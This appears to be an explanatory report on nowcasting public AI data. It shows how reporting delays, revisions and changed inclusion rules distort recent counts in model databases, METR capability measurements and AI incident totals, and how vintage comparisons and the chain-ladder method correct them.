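# Nowcasting AI capability and deployment from delayed and revised public data

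## What nowcasting is and why recent AI data mislead

Nowcasting means estimating the present or very recent value of a quantity before the complete data are in. The estimate is called a *nowcast*. Health agencies need nowcasts because on any Monday some people who fell ill last week have not yet seen a doctor, and some doctors have not yet filed their forms. Public data on AI have a similar problem. Records of new models, tests of what those models can do, counts of accidents and surveys of use arrive late, and their publishers often revise them afterwards. The newest figures, which most readers want, are therefore the least reliable.

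Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025), in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, distinguish nowcasting from forecasting: a nowcast estimates events that have occurred or are occurring, and that remain unknown only because observation or reporting lags behind. Some uses of the term extend slightly into the future. *A Bayesian Approach to Real-Time Monitoring and Forecasting of Chinese Foodborne Diseases* includes the very near future in its definition, and economists nowcast quarters that still have weeks to run. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020), on COVID-19 infections, uses "forenowcasting" for estimating next week's infections regardless of when they are reported.

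Smoothing differs from nowcasting. It replaces each value in a series with an average of its neighbours, which reduces noise and makes the general shape easier to see. It treats every value as final, so if the last few values are too low because reports are still arriving, smoothing produces a cleaner-looking decline. A nowcast raises those values, using what analysts know about past delays. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* describes an epidemic-tracking model that does both, but only the part that models delay estimates the missing cases.

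### Where the methods come from

Insurers also face this problem. At the end of a year, an insurer owes money for accidents that have happened but for which nobody has yet filed a claim. Actuaries call these claims "incurred but not reported", and the insurer must hold a reserve to cover them. The usual way to estimate them is the chain ladder method. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) describes its main assumption, which is that running claim totals grow by the same factor at a given step, whatever the accident period. Actuaries calculate the factors from older periods, where nearly all claims have arrived, and apply them to the newer totals to estimate the claims still to come.

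Epidemiologists had the same problem in the 1980s, when an AIDS diagnosis could take months to reach the national register, so the newest counts always ran low. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for disease surveillance, traces its method to a 1986 proposal by the actuary G. Taylor, which biostatisticians applied to HIV/AIDS data and later to Ebola and COVID-19. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026), a study of late reports of armed conflict, traces the statistical technique to papers by Zeger and co-workers in 1989 and Lawless in 1994.

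Central banks use the same name for a different task. Statistical agencies publish figures such as gross domestic product weeks to months after the period ends, and then revise them. Several of the US Federal Reserve's regional banks therefore estimate the current quarter's output from data that come out sooner, and update the estimate as more data arrive. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, likewise define a nowcast as a running estimate that ends when the agency releases the official number. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) reserves nowcasting "in the narrow sense" for the other task, estimating events that have occurred but have not yet been recorded. Nowcasting AI capability and deployment requires both.

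Few published studies have applied nowcasting to AI data. One, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used public health tools to correct counts of AI incidents for reporting delay. Most of the evidence that nowcasting methods work comes from diseases, insurance claims and economic statistics, and it applies to AI only to the extent that delays in AI data are similarly regular.

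### Four ways a series misleads about the present

**Late reports.** Every record has an *event date*, when the counted event happened (such as a model's release or an incident), and a *report date*, when it entered the public data source being used. The *reporting delay* is the time between them.

Reporting delays can make a constant release rate look like a decline. Suppose developers release 100 models in each of three months, and a database today shows 95 from the oldest month, 80 from the middle one and 50 from the latest. A plot of these counts shows a 47% fall, even though developers released the same number each month. *Completeness* is the share of a period's eventual total recorded so far. Here it is 95%, 80% and 50%, and its decline accounts for all of the apparent fall in releases.

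Incomplete data can hide real growth in the same way. Suppose releases had grown by 10% a month, from 100 to 110 and then 121. With the same completeness, the visible counts would be 95, 88 and about 60, a drop of more than a third. Releases in the latest month would have to reach 190 for the visible count to match the first month's 95.

If a month's count of 50 were known to be half complete, the forecaster could divide by 0.5 to get 100. The completeness of the latest month isn't known, so the forecaster has to estimate it from how earlier months filled up. *Right truncation*, the absence from the data of events that have happened but have not yet been recorded, can bias this estimate. A model released last week can appear in today's file only if its delay was under a week, so the average delay over recent entries comes out too short, and recent months look more complete than they are.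 To avoid this, statisticians arrange the data in a *reporting triangle*, a table of counts by event period and delay whose lower right part is still unknown. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes nowcasting as turning the triangle into a square.

Reporting delays can have a large effect. A *vintage* is a dataset as it stood on a given date, and comparing two vintages shows how much data arrived late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED, a database of armed conflict, every Sunday for eleven months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June vintage held 445 events in Africa, and the late December vintage held 870. Data breaches are reported even more slowly. In *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024), the count for January 2022 was 5 at the end of that month and 91 by the end of the year.

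The early arrivals are also a biased sample. Razakason and colleagues found that events with more deaths reached the database sooner. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the largest public catalogue of AI models, has a similar bias. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds famous models within days but can take months to add obscure ones. *Backfill* is the later addition of records with past event dates. Some backfill is simply late, and some comes from deliberate searching, as when Epoch AI adds older models that its staff have newly identified as notable.

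**Revised values.** A *revision* is a change to an already published value. One example in AI involves the *time horizon*, a capability measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes 50% of the time. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that on 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting that had affected its measurements. Late reports nearly always make a recent count too low, but revisions can move a value in either direction, so no simple scaling rule can correct for them.

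**Changed inclusion rules.** An *inclusion rule* determines what a dataset counts, and in a survey it includes the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and in November 2025 it widened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in "any business function" (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). A line through answers to both questions contains a *splice*, a join between two series measured under different inclusion rules, and some of the movement there comes from the change in wording.

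**Events never recorded.** *Ascertainment* is the share of real events that will ever be recorded. Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to check it, because companies testing them must report every collision to the state. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports from 2019 to early 2025 with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. The database had at most 4 driverless-car incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22. They found no significant match between the two series even after shifting one by up to six months, so they ruled out delay as the main cause of the difference.

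Waiting helps with late reports, but only partly with revisions, since a publisher can always revise again. It doesn't help when a question has changed or when no journalist wrote about a collision.

### The public record of AI

Five kinds of public data carry most of what outsiders know about the pace of AI, and each has its own characteristic weakness.

Model databases list releases with details such as the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's database has over 3,500 models. Its main problem is that models are added late, but incomplete entries matter too, because an estimate of training compute may be added long after the model's name.

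Capability measurements come from METR and from projects such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. METR publishes results when it is confident in them, and it skips some models. It tells readers not to treat its list as "a complete record of the most capable models". Revision is the main risk for anyone using the series, because a change to the tasks or the fitting can change published figures.

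The main collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, whose entries come from volunteers, and a monitor that gathers clusters of news articles, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards, a separate category. The paper argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

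Surveys measure AI use. The Census Bureau's estimate of the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) presents that series alongside the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals. Surveys have few late reports, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

Companies disclose information about their finances and computing, and occasionally about what happens inside their labs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much else stays private. METR could publish its broad conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted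 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

| Kind of data | What it measures | Who publishes it | How often | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model databases | Releases, training compute, size | Epoch AI | Near-daily additions | Late reports |
| Capability measurements | Task length or benchmark performance | METR, Epoch AI | Irregularly | Revised values |
| Incident databases | Harms involving AI systems | AI Incident Database, OECD | As reports come in | Events never recorded |
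| Business and household surveys | Share of firms or people using AI | Census Bureau, Real-Time Population Survey | Every two weeks for firms; in waves for individuals | Changed inclusion rules |
| Company disclosures | Spending, revenue, internal use of AI | Companies and outside assessors | Quarterly accounts; otherwise irregularly | Events never recorded |

### What the error does to a forecast

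A simple extrapolation needs a starting level and a rate of growth. For a quantity that doubles every D days, the forecast h days ahead is

L × 2^(h/D)

where L is today's level. A forecaster usually takes L from the last point or two of a series and D from the slope of the last several. Both therefore rest on the stretch of data where completeness is lowest and where there has been least time for corrections. If L is half what it should be, the forecast is half what it should be at every horizon. An error in D gets worse the further out one looks.

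In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated its trend. The doubling time over the whole series hardly changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but for models since 2023 it dropped from about 165 days to about 131 (METR, 2026). That drop raises the forecast growth over one year from 4.6 times today's level to 6.9 times, and after two years the two forecasts differ by more than a factor of two.

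Errors that affect every model alike distort a trend's slope less than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Late reporting does more harm because it affects the newest points most, which distorts the slope as well as lowering the level.

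*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an extrapolation that went wrong. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra was guessing over 100 hours by the end of the year.

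Late data explain only part of this. Opus 4.6 was not yet out in January, so no correction for delay could have included its 12-hour estimate in the forecast's starting level. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both public before the end of 2025, got their METR figures only on 3 and 4 February, so data on models already released were also incomplete when Cotra made the forecast. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is still hard to judge how bad the January forecast was, because its median was well above 16 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above that level were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

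*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) points out that most forecasting models treat their input values as fixed. Razakason and colleagues add that a forecast that treats the newest counts as complete will probably be biased and understate its uncertainty. One remedy is to discard the newest data. The 2020 paper describes disease forecasts that ignored the last 12 weeks, and *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* reports that most health surveillance still either shows uncorrected figures or cuts the series short. Cutting is safe enough when the disease changes slowly, but with a doubling time of 131 days, 12 weeks is nearly two thirds of a doubling. The alternative is to estimate the missing reports and forecast from the corrected series. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) cites work in which a forecasting model became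 more accurate when it was given a fairly accurate nowcast.

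## Checking how late and how incomplete a source is

To estimate the missing reports, a forecaster needs to know how quickly a source becomes complete. Publishers of AI data rarely publish this rate, but forecasters can usually work it out by comparing vintages, because old copies of the data survive.

The audit takes six steps:

1. Find out which date each record carries. A file with both an event date and a report date gives the reporting delay directly. If it has only an event date, the delay has to come from comparing vintages.
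2. Read the documentation for stated lags, and note whether the publisher measured them or is describing an aim.
3. Collect older vintages. Web archives, version histories, earlier annual reports and copies that other people downloaded will all do.
4. Choose a past period, such as the models released in March, and count it in each vintage, using event dates and the same filters every time.
5. Divide the earlier count by the later one. The result estimates completeness at the age the period had reached in the earlier vintage.
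6. Look for batches, meaning groups of related records, often with old event dates, that entered at about the same time.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate steps 4 and 5. An analyst has copies of a model database from 1 June and 1 December, and counts the models released each month from February to May.

| Release month | Age on 1 June | Count in June copy | Count in December copy | Completeness on 1 June |
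|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3 months | 74 | 80 | 93% |
| March | 2 months | 70 | 82 | 85% |
| April | 1 month | 59 | 79 | 75% |
| May | just ended | 42 | 84 | 50% |

Releases seem to fall from 74 to 42 in the June copy but are flat at around 80 in the December copy. In this example, a month that has just ended is about half complete, so the analyst should expect the November count in the December copy to be about half complete too. The December counts aren't final either, so true completeness in June was somewhat lower than the figures in the last column. Comparing individual records as well as totals also helps, because a publisher may delete or redate some records while adding others, and the changes can cancel out.

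### Epoch AI's model database

Epoch AI's *Records* page documents one date for each model, "Publication date", which is the day the developer published, announced or released the model. The page lists no field for the day Epoch AI added the model. An older manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, describes a "Last modified" field, but the software updates it at every edit, so correcting a typo in a 2015 model's entry today would set the field to today's date. A single copy of the file therefore can't give the reporting delay.

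Some of the event dates are approximate. When Epoch AI's staff know only the month of a release, they enter the 15th, and when they know only the year, they enter 1 July. Entering the 15th doesn't affect monthly counts, but entering 1 July moves models released in other months into July, so a small July bump in an older year may come only from this rule.

Epoch AI states on its *Inclusion* page that lags range from days for famous models to months for obscure ones. On the database's main page, it gives a lag of two weeks for major models and says that staff add others periodically, when they review the research literature. An automated search looks for new releases every week. These are all aims, so a forecaster who needs the actual delays has to measure them.

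These are only aims, but they show that no single completeness figure can describe the whole database. A count of the best-known models might be nearly complete after a month, while a count of all models is still far from complete. Coverage also varies by subject. Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018 (1,801 and 536 models in June 2026) and probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation.

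The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put it at over 3,700 by 24 November, and the *Records* page gives 3,731 for late November. It therefore grew by 186 models in about five and a half months, or roughly 34 a month. The 186 include backfill and leave out recent releases that nobody had yet entered, so they don't measure how many models developers released in that period.

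An analyst can't complete step 4 with these totals, because Epoch AI doesn't break them down by release month. The step requires two complete files. The current one is easy to get, since Epoch AI's *Database updates* page describes a downloadable file that refreshes daily. Anyone who saves it each week will have a usable set of vintages within a year, and can date a model's entry to within a week by finding the first saved copy that includes it. Records are simple to match between copies because every model has a unique name in the file.

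Older files also survive in other people's hands. The data-sharing site DataHub hosts a copy that it describes as covering over 2,800 models. A student project, the *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, which was online by April 2026, describes a master file of about 3,237 models, along with separate files for subsets. Comparing its numbers with those from late November gives a rough idea of which parts of the database grow fastest:

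| Part of the database | Student's copy | Late November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | about 3,237 | 3,731 | 15% |
| Large-scale models (possibly over 10²³ operations in training) | about 491 | 521 | 6% |
| Frontier models (among the largest by training compute at release) | about 137 | 138 | 1% |

The frontier list is probably still missing recent models, although the last row might make it look practically complete. Leading developers released many models in 2026, but a model can only join the list once Epoch AI has an estimate of its training compute, which staff often add later. The definition of a frontier model may also have changed. Epoch AI's main page counts a model as frontier if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it came out, while the *Records* page uses the top 5. A tighter rule would remove old entries while new ones arrived.

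A source's documentation can also be out of date. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* page still described "over two thousand" models, while its *Inclusion* page gave a count of 3,545. A dataset size stated without a date is little use for an audit.

A source can also list a model without the fact a forecaster wants about it. In November, 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%) had a figure for training compute, and only 225 (6%) had one for training cost. Some of the missing figures will never be added, because the developers disclosed too little. A forecaster who studies training compute should therefore repeat steps 4 and 5 counting only the models that have a compute estimate. Completeness measured this way will rise more slowly than completeness measured by counting every listed model.

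The 2024 manual mentions a project, planned in autumn 2023, to add 1,000 more systems. A batch that large raises the counts for earlier years rather than the year the staff added it. If such a project falls between two vintages of the data, the older vintage will look less complete than ordinary delay would make it. A forecaster who used the ratio between the two vintages to correct recent months would then correct them by too much.

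### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's page on its own delays covers only part of the delay that matters to a forecaster. The database's *Apps and Summaries* describes "Reporting Lag" as the gap between an incident and the publication of the first report about it. For a user of the database, the reporting delay lasts until an editor adds the incident. If a local newspaper covers a fake video the next day and an editor finds the article and adds the incident six months later, the lag on the database's page is one day, but the reporting delay is six months.

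Entry dates are fairly easy to recover for the AI Incident Database. Each incident has an ID number, and the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes regular roundups of the IDs added in the previous three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), for example, covers IDs 1153 to 1253, which were added from August to October 2025. Readers can therefore use an incident's ID to place its entry date within a three-month window. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database also offers downloadable snapshots, which can be used directly as vintages.

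The event dates are less reliable. Some harms have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use or when the harm ended. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, four have no date, and 18 of the other 144 are dated the first of a month, compared with about five expected by chance. Editors are probably entering the first when they know only the month. Two incidents are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for an unknown day.

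The same 148 incidents make a good test for batches. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists each with its event date, and sorting them by date gives this:

| When the incident happened | New entries, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| No date given | 4 |

Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April lists 109 new entries, and the next roundup lists 148. Only 56 of those 148 incidents (38%) happened in the three months in which they were entered. A chart of entries by quarter would show a 36% increase between the two roundups, even though most of the incidents in the later total happened before the quarter in which they were counted.

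Some of the old incidents were added because Atherton searched for them. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through the local press. Fifteen of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, of which six date from 2025, one from April 2026 and eight from May. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country, because they partly reflect what editors researched during the period. For the February to April roundup, he had similarly run concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news sources for incidents the database had missed.

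The search also distorts the most recent months. Of the 56 incidents that happened within the window, 28 date from May, 13 from June and 15 from July. Without the eight from Kosovo, May has 20. The remaining drop is consistent with late reporting, because editors had two more months to find the May incidents than the July ones, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence. The cutoff lowered the July count further, since Atherton notes that editors processed several notable incidents from late July too late for the roundup.

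### Yearly incident totals in Stanford's AI Index

Most people see these data as a yearly total in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Each edition is a vintage, so comparing editions can show how much the total for a given year changes after publication.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 123 incidents in 2023, a rise of 32.3%. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 233 in 2024, a rise of 56.4%, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 in 2025, up from 233. The previous year's totals used in the first two reports can be calculated from their growth rates. A 56.4% rise to 233, for instance, implies 149 incidents in 2023, compared with the 123 reported a year earlier.

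| Edition | Newest year | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (for 2023) | 93 (for 2022, worked out) | 32% |
| 2025 | 233 (for 2024) | 149 (for 2023, worked out) | 56% |
| 2026 | 362 (for 2025) | 233 (for 2024) | 55% (worked out) |

The series stops there, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) took its incident count from a different database, AIAAIC.

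Stanford HAI's AI Index counted 123 AI incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition and 149 in its 2025 edition, an increase of 21%. The first count was therefore at most 83% complete. Footnotes in the 2025 and 2026 editions explain that the counts keep changing, including those for past years. The 2026 edition also gives the incident database's "reliability and stable incident records" as the reason for preferring it. Individual records may well be stable even though the yearly totals change.

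The total for 2024 is 233 in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. Editors added 26 incidents to 2023 in the year after its first count, so it would be odd if they had added none to 2024. More likely, the 2026 edition reprinted the old figure. Our World in Data keeps dated copies of the series from both editions, which can be compared to check this. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) covers 2012 to 2024, and *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) covers 2012 to 2025. If the two copies match for every year through 2024, Stanford HAI added 2025 to the old series without updating earlier years. If other past years changed and 2024 didn't, the unchanged total needs another explanation.

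The count of 362 incidents for 2025 is already out of date. The edition came out in April 2026, and from May to July editors added 41 more incidents that happened in 2025. Unless they also removed or merged some, the total had reached at least 403 by the end of July, so the published figure was at most 90% complete. The true share is probably lower, because editors will have added more 2025 incidents since.

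### When a comparison of first-published figures is fair

If the 2026 edition of the AI Index reprinted the old figure for 2024, the rise from 233 to 362 compares two years at about the same age. Each number is the first that the AI Index published for its year, in the April after the year ended. The 56% rise in the 2025 edition instead compares 233, which was a few months old, with the 2023 figure of 149, which had been growing for an extra year. Measured from the first-published figure for 2023, which was 123, the rise in 2024 was 89%.

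Like-for-like growth in incidents was 60% from 2022 to 2023, 89% from 2023 to 2024 and 55% from 2024 to 2025, which suggests that growth sped up and then slowed. The headline rates of 32%, 56% and 55% suggest instead that it sped up and then held steady. The 60% figure, where the AI Index reported 32%, comes from the only matching pair of counts for 2022 and 2023, which were 93 and 149 when each was about a year old.

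The first counts show that growth slowed sharply in 2025 only if each year's first count captured the same share of its eventual total. Each count must have been taken the same length of time after the year it covers, with the same editorial effort and the same inclusion rule. If any of these changes, two first-published counts can be as mismatched as a new count and an old one.

There is some evidence that the share varies. The security company Surfshark downloaded the database on 16 June 2023 and counted 91 incidents for 2022. The 2024 edition of the AI Index used 93, so the 2022 total was about 98% complete five and a half months after the year ended. The 2023 total was no more than 83% complete a little under four months after its year ended. The two totals were counted at somewhat different ages, and each year gives only one observation. But if the first count for 2023 was unusually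 low, the 89% is too high. The mismatched 56% is then probably a floor, since 2024 had had less time to collect late reports than 2023.

A few weeks can matter too. The news site TechRound reported Cybernews's count of 346 incidents for 2025, while the AI Index gives 362. Both counts come from early 2026. The gap may reflect different counting rules or incidents that editors added between the two counts. Compared with Stanford HAI's 233 incidents for 2024, Cybernews's figure gives growth of 48%, and the AI Index figure gives 55%.

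Changes in search effort are the hardest to allow for, and one will affect the next edition of the AI Index. The first count for 2025 came before Atherton's work on Kosovo, so it missed at least the six 2025 incidents he later found. The first count for 2026 will include the eight from May and any others the new searches find. Comparing the two first counts would show a rise even if harms had stayed level. To avoid this, an analyst could wait until the searches have gone back over 2025 and then recount both years from the database, or leave out the countries that editors searched specially.

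Analysts can also understate growth, commonly by comparing an older year's latest total with the newest year's first count. If 2024 had gained 21% after its first count, as 2023 did, its total would now be about 282, and the first count of 362 for 2025 would show growth of only 28%. A fair comparison would scale up 2025 by the same 21%, to about 438, which returns growth to 55%.

A comparison with an incomplete period is still safe when the missing data could only strengthen the result. In January 2026, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The newer count was higher even though it covered two fewer months and editors had had less time to add reports. If it had been lower, nobody could have said whether incidents had fallen without first estimating how many reports were still to come.

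## Correcting recent counts with a reporting triangle

Comparing two vintages shows how complete one month's count was at one age. A reporting triangle combines every month's history, so a forecaster can estimate how complete counts are at each age and correct the recent ones. The standard way to fill in the triangle is the chain ladder method, which comes from insurance.

### Building the triangle

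Every record needs an event date and a report date. If a database publishes only event dates, as Epoch AI's does, the report dates have to come from saved copies of the database. The first copy doesn't show when its records were added. If it dates from the end of January, a model released that January has a delay of zero months, but one released the previous October could have been added at any time since. The triangle should therefore start with January's releases.

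The forecaster then counts records by event month and by delay in calendar months. An incident on 30 January that is recorded on 2 February has a delay of one month, even though only three days passed. This is not a problem if the forecaster counts every delay the same way.

The triangle below is a constructed example for an incident database at the end of April. It assumes every report arrives within three months.

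| Event month | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| February | 24 | 12 | 6 | ? | 42 |
| March | 28 | 15 | ? | ? | 43 |
| April | 30 | ? | ? | ? | 30 |

A chart of the last column shows three steady months, then a 30% fall. The four newest cells, on the diagonal from April's 30 up to January's 4, all count records added during April.

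### Filling in the missing cells

The first step is to compute a running total of each row from left to right, which gives the number of records that had arrived by each delay.

| Event month | By delay 0 | By delay 1 | By delay 2 | By delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| February | 24 | 36 | 42 | |
| March | 28 | 43 | | |
| April | 30 | | | |

Next come the growth factors. Each one is *Supervising the Chain Ladder*'s "sum of one column divided by the sum of the column before it", using only the months that have both figures:

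- delay 0 to 1: (30 + 36 + 43) / (20 + 24 + 28) = 109/72 = 1.514
- delay 1 to 2: (36 + 42) / (30 + 36) = 78/66 = 1.182
- delay 2 to 3: 40/36 = 1.111

Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, points out that each factor is an average of the separate months' ratios, weighted toward months with more records. Here the three ratios behind the first factor are 1.50, 1.50 and 1.54. Ratios this close together are a good sign, since the method needs each month's count to grow by similar proportions as late records arrive.

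The last step is to multiply each month's total by all its remaining factors. April has three left, so its multiplier is 1.514 × 1.182 × 1.111, or 1.988. Dividing 1 by the multiplier gives the month's estimated completeness.

| Event month | Total so far | Multiplier | Nowcast | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 1 | 40 | 100% |
| February | 42 | 1.111 | 47 | 90% |
| March | 43 | 1.313 | 56 | 76% |
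| April | 30 | 1.988 | 60 | 50% |

Incidents rose by about half between January and April, and the fall in the raw totals came entirely from late reports.

The newest month is also the least certain. Each April record adds two to April's nowcast, so if 25 early reports had happened to arrive instead of 30, the estimate would be about 50. At the other end of the triangle, the factor 1.111 is estimated from January alone. In *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, Mack (1997) describes both as well-known weak points. The standard error for the newest year in his liability insurance example was 150% of the estimated outstanding claims. A month with no reports yet gets a nowcast of zero, however many are on the way. This is a risk for small counts, such as incidents in one country. The software in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*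 includes an adjustment for such zeros.

Simple multipliers have nonetheless done well in real use. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared daily estimates from eight methods, made from November 2021 to April 2022, with later, more complete data. Most methods removed roughly 80% of the error in the uncorrected national figures. For the individual German states, a simple multiplication-factor model had the best overall score, narrowly ahead of much more elaborate models.

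### When the assumptions fail

Mack says the chain ladder does not deserve its reputation for needing almost no assumptions. For AI data, the three most important assumptions are a stable delay pattern, a known maximum delay, and event months that are independent of each other. Changing the example shows how much each one matters.

The nowcast assumes a stable delay pattern. If the editors fell behind and entered only 40% of April's incidents by the end of the month, instead of the usual 50%, the 30 records stand for 75 incidents, but the nowcast is still 60. If they sped up and entered 60%, the true number is 50 and the nowcast is 20% too high. April's count alone can't show whether there were more incidents or faster entry. The rest of the newest diagonal gives a clue, because a general slowdown would also have cut the number of March records added in April. March's count grew by a factor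 of 1.54, slightly above earlier months, so the example shows no sign of a slowdown.

In November 2021, hospitals in the German state of Saxony were overwhelmed and early reporting dropped suddenly. Wolffram and colleagues found that this made most models' nowcasts for the state too low. Delays can also shorten quickly. During Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak, officials asked local health authorities to pass on suspected cases of a severe kidney complication without the usual quality checks. In *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, Höhle and an der Heiden found that the delay distribution changed during the outbreak and built a model that allows for this.

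The delay pattern also has to come from the same kind of records as the count being corrected. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* tested nowcasting each age group with the delays of the whole population. The overall error score rose by 14%. For children under five, whose reports arrived fastest, it more than doubled, mostly because the nowcasts were too high. Multipliers from all of Epoch AI's database would inflate a count of famous models in the same way, because famous models are added fastest. A separate triangle for famous models avoids this, but its counts are smaller and noisier.

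**A known maximum delay.** Suppose that a tenth of all reports take longer than three months. Every nowcast in the example is then 10% too low, and the true April figure is about 66. The growth from January to April is still right, since all four months are short by the same share. But if a forecaster joins these months to older ones, whose late reports have already come in, the combined series shows a false 10% dip at the join.

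Most of the German teams assumed that no report took longer than about 40 days, yet totals were still rising by more than 3% after 70 days. Their nowcasts were slightly too low, most clearly for days two weeks in the past, when most of the few missing reports were very late ones. When Wolffram and colleagues reran the simple multiplier model with a maximum delay of 80 days, it improved at every level, from age groups to the whole country. The problem is harder with AI data, because editors may add incidents or models years later.

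**Independent months.** The method treats each event month as separate evidence about delays, so chance errors in different months tend to cancel out. They don't cancel if something affects all months at the same time. Suppose that in April an editor searched old news stories and found five extra incidents each for January, February and March. All three growth factors rise, to 1.583, 1.258 and 1.25, and their product goes from 1.99 to 2.49. April's nowcast jumps from 60 to 75, although the search found nothing dated April, and March's goes from 56 to 75, although the search added only five records to it. The nowcasts are too high because the multipliers project a single search forward as if it were a regular pattern of late reporting. Atherton's work on Kosovo's election could have this effect on a triangle built from the AI Incident Database.

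Insurers call these *calendar-year effects*, and they may explain some large prediction errors. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) compared chain-ladder predictions from US insurance data for 1988 to 1997 with what insurers paid over the following decade. For the median portfolio, later payments were only 70% of the predicted amount. The paper describes this as consistent with industry-wide changes in the late 1990s, though its test can't distinguish them from chance.

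Deletions cause another kind of failure. In January 2022 the German state of Bremen removed a batch of hospital records, presumably because they were wrong, and the nowcasts made just before were much too high. The chain ladder can handle deletions that happen at a regular rate, but it can't predict a one-off clean-up.

The method also assumes that a month's later growth is proportional to its early count. To check this, Mack recommends plotting each month's count at one delay against its count at the next, where the points should lie around a straight line through zero. In his liability data the first step failed this check, because years with low early claims tended to grow by a larger factor than years with high ones. A model database could also fail it if staff enter 40 models from one conference on its opening day. That month's early count would be high, but it may get only the usual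 number of late reports, in which case the multiplier would overestimate the total.

The method suits some data better than others. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) applied it to two sets of insurance claims whose final cost was already known. Its estimate of outstanding claims was 5% too low for accident insurance and 27% too low for liability insurance, a shortfall of more than twice the method's own standard error. To find out how well a series suits the method, one can rebuild the triangle as it stood at earlier dates and compare the nowcasts with the data that later arrived.

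### Right truncation and the likelihood that corrects for it

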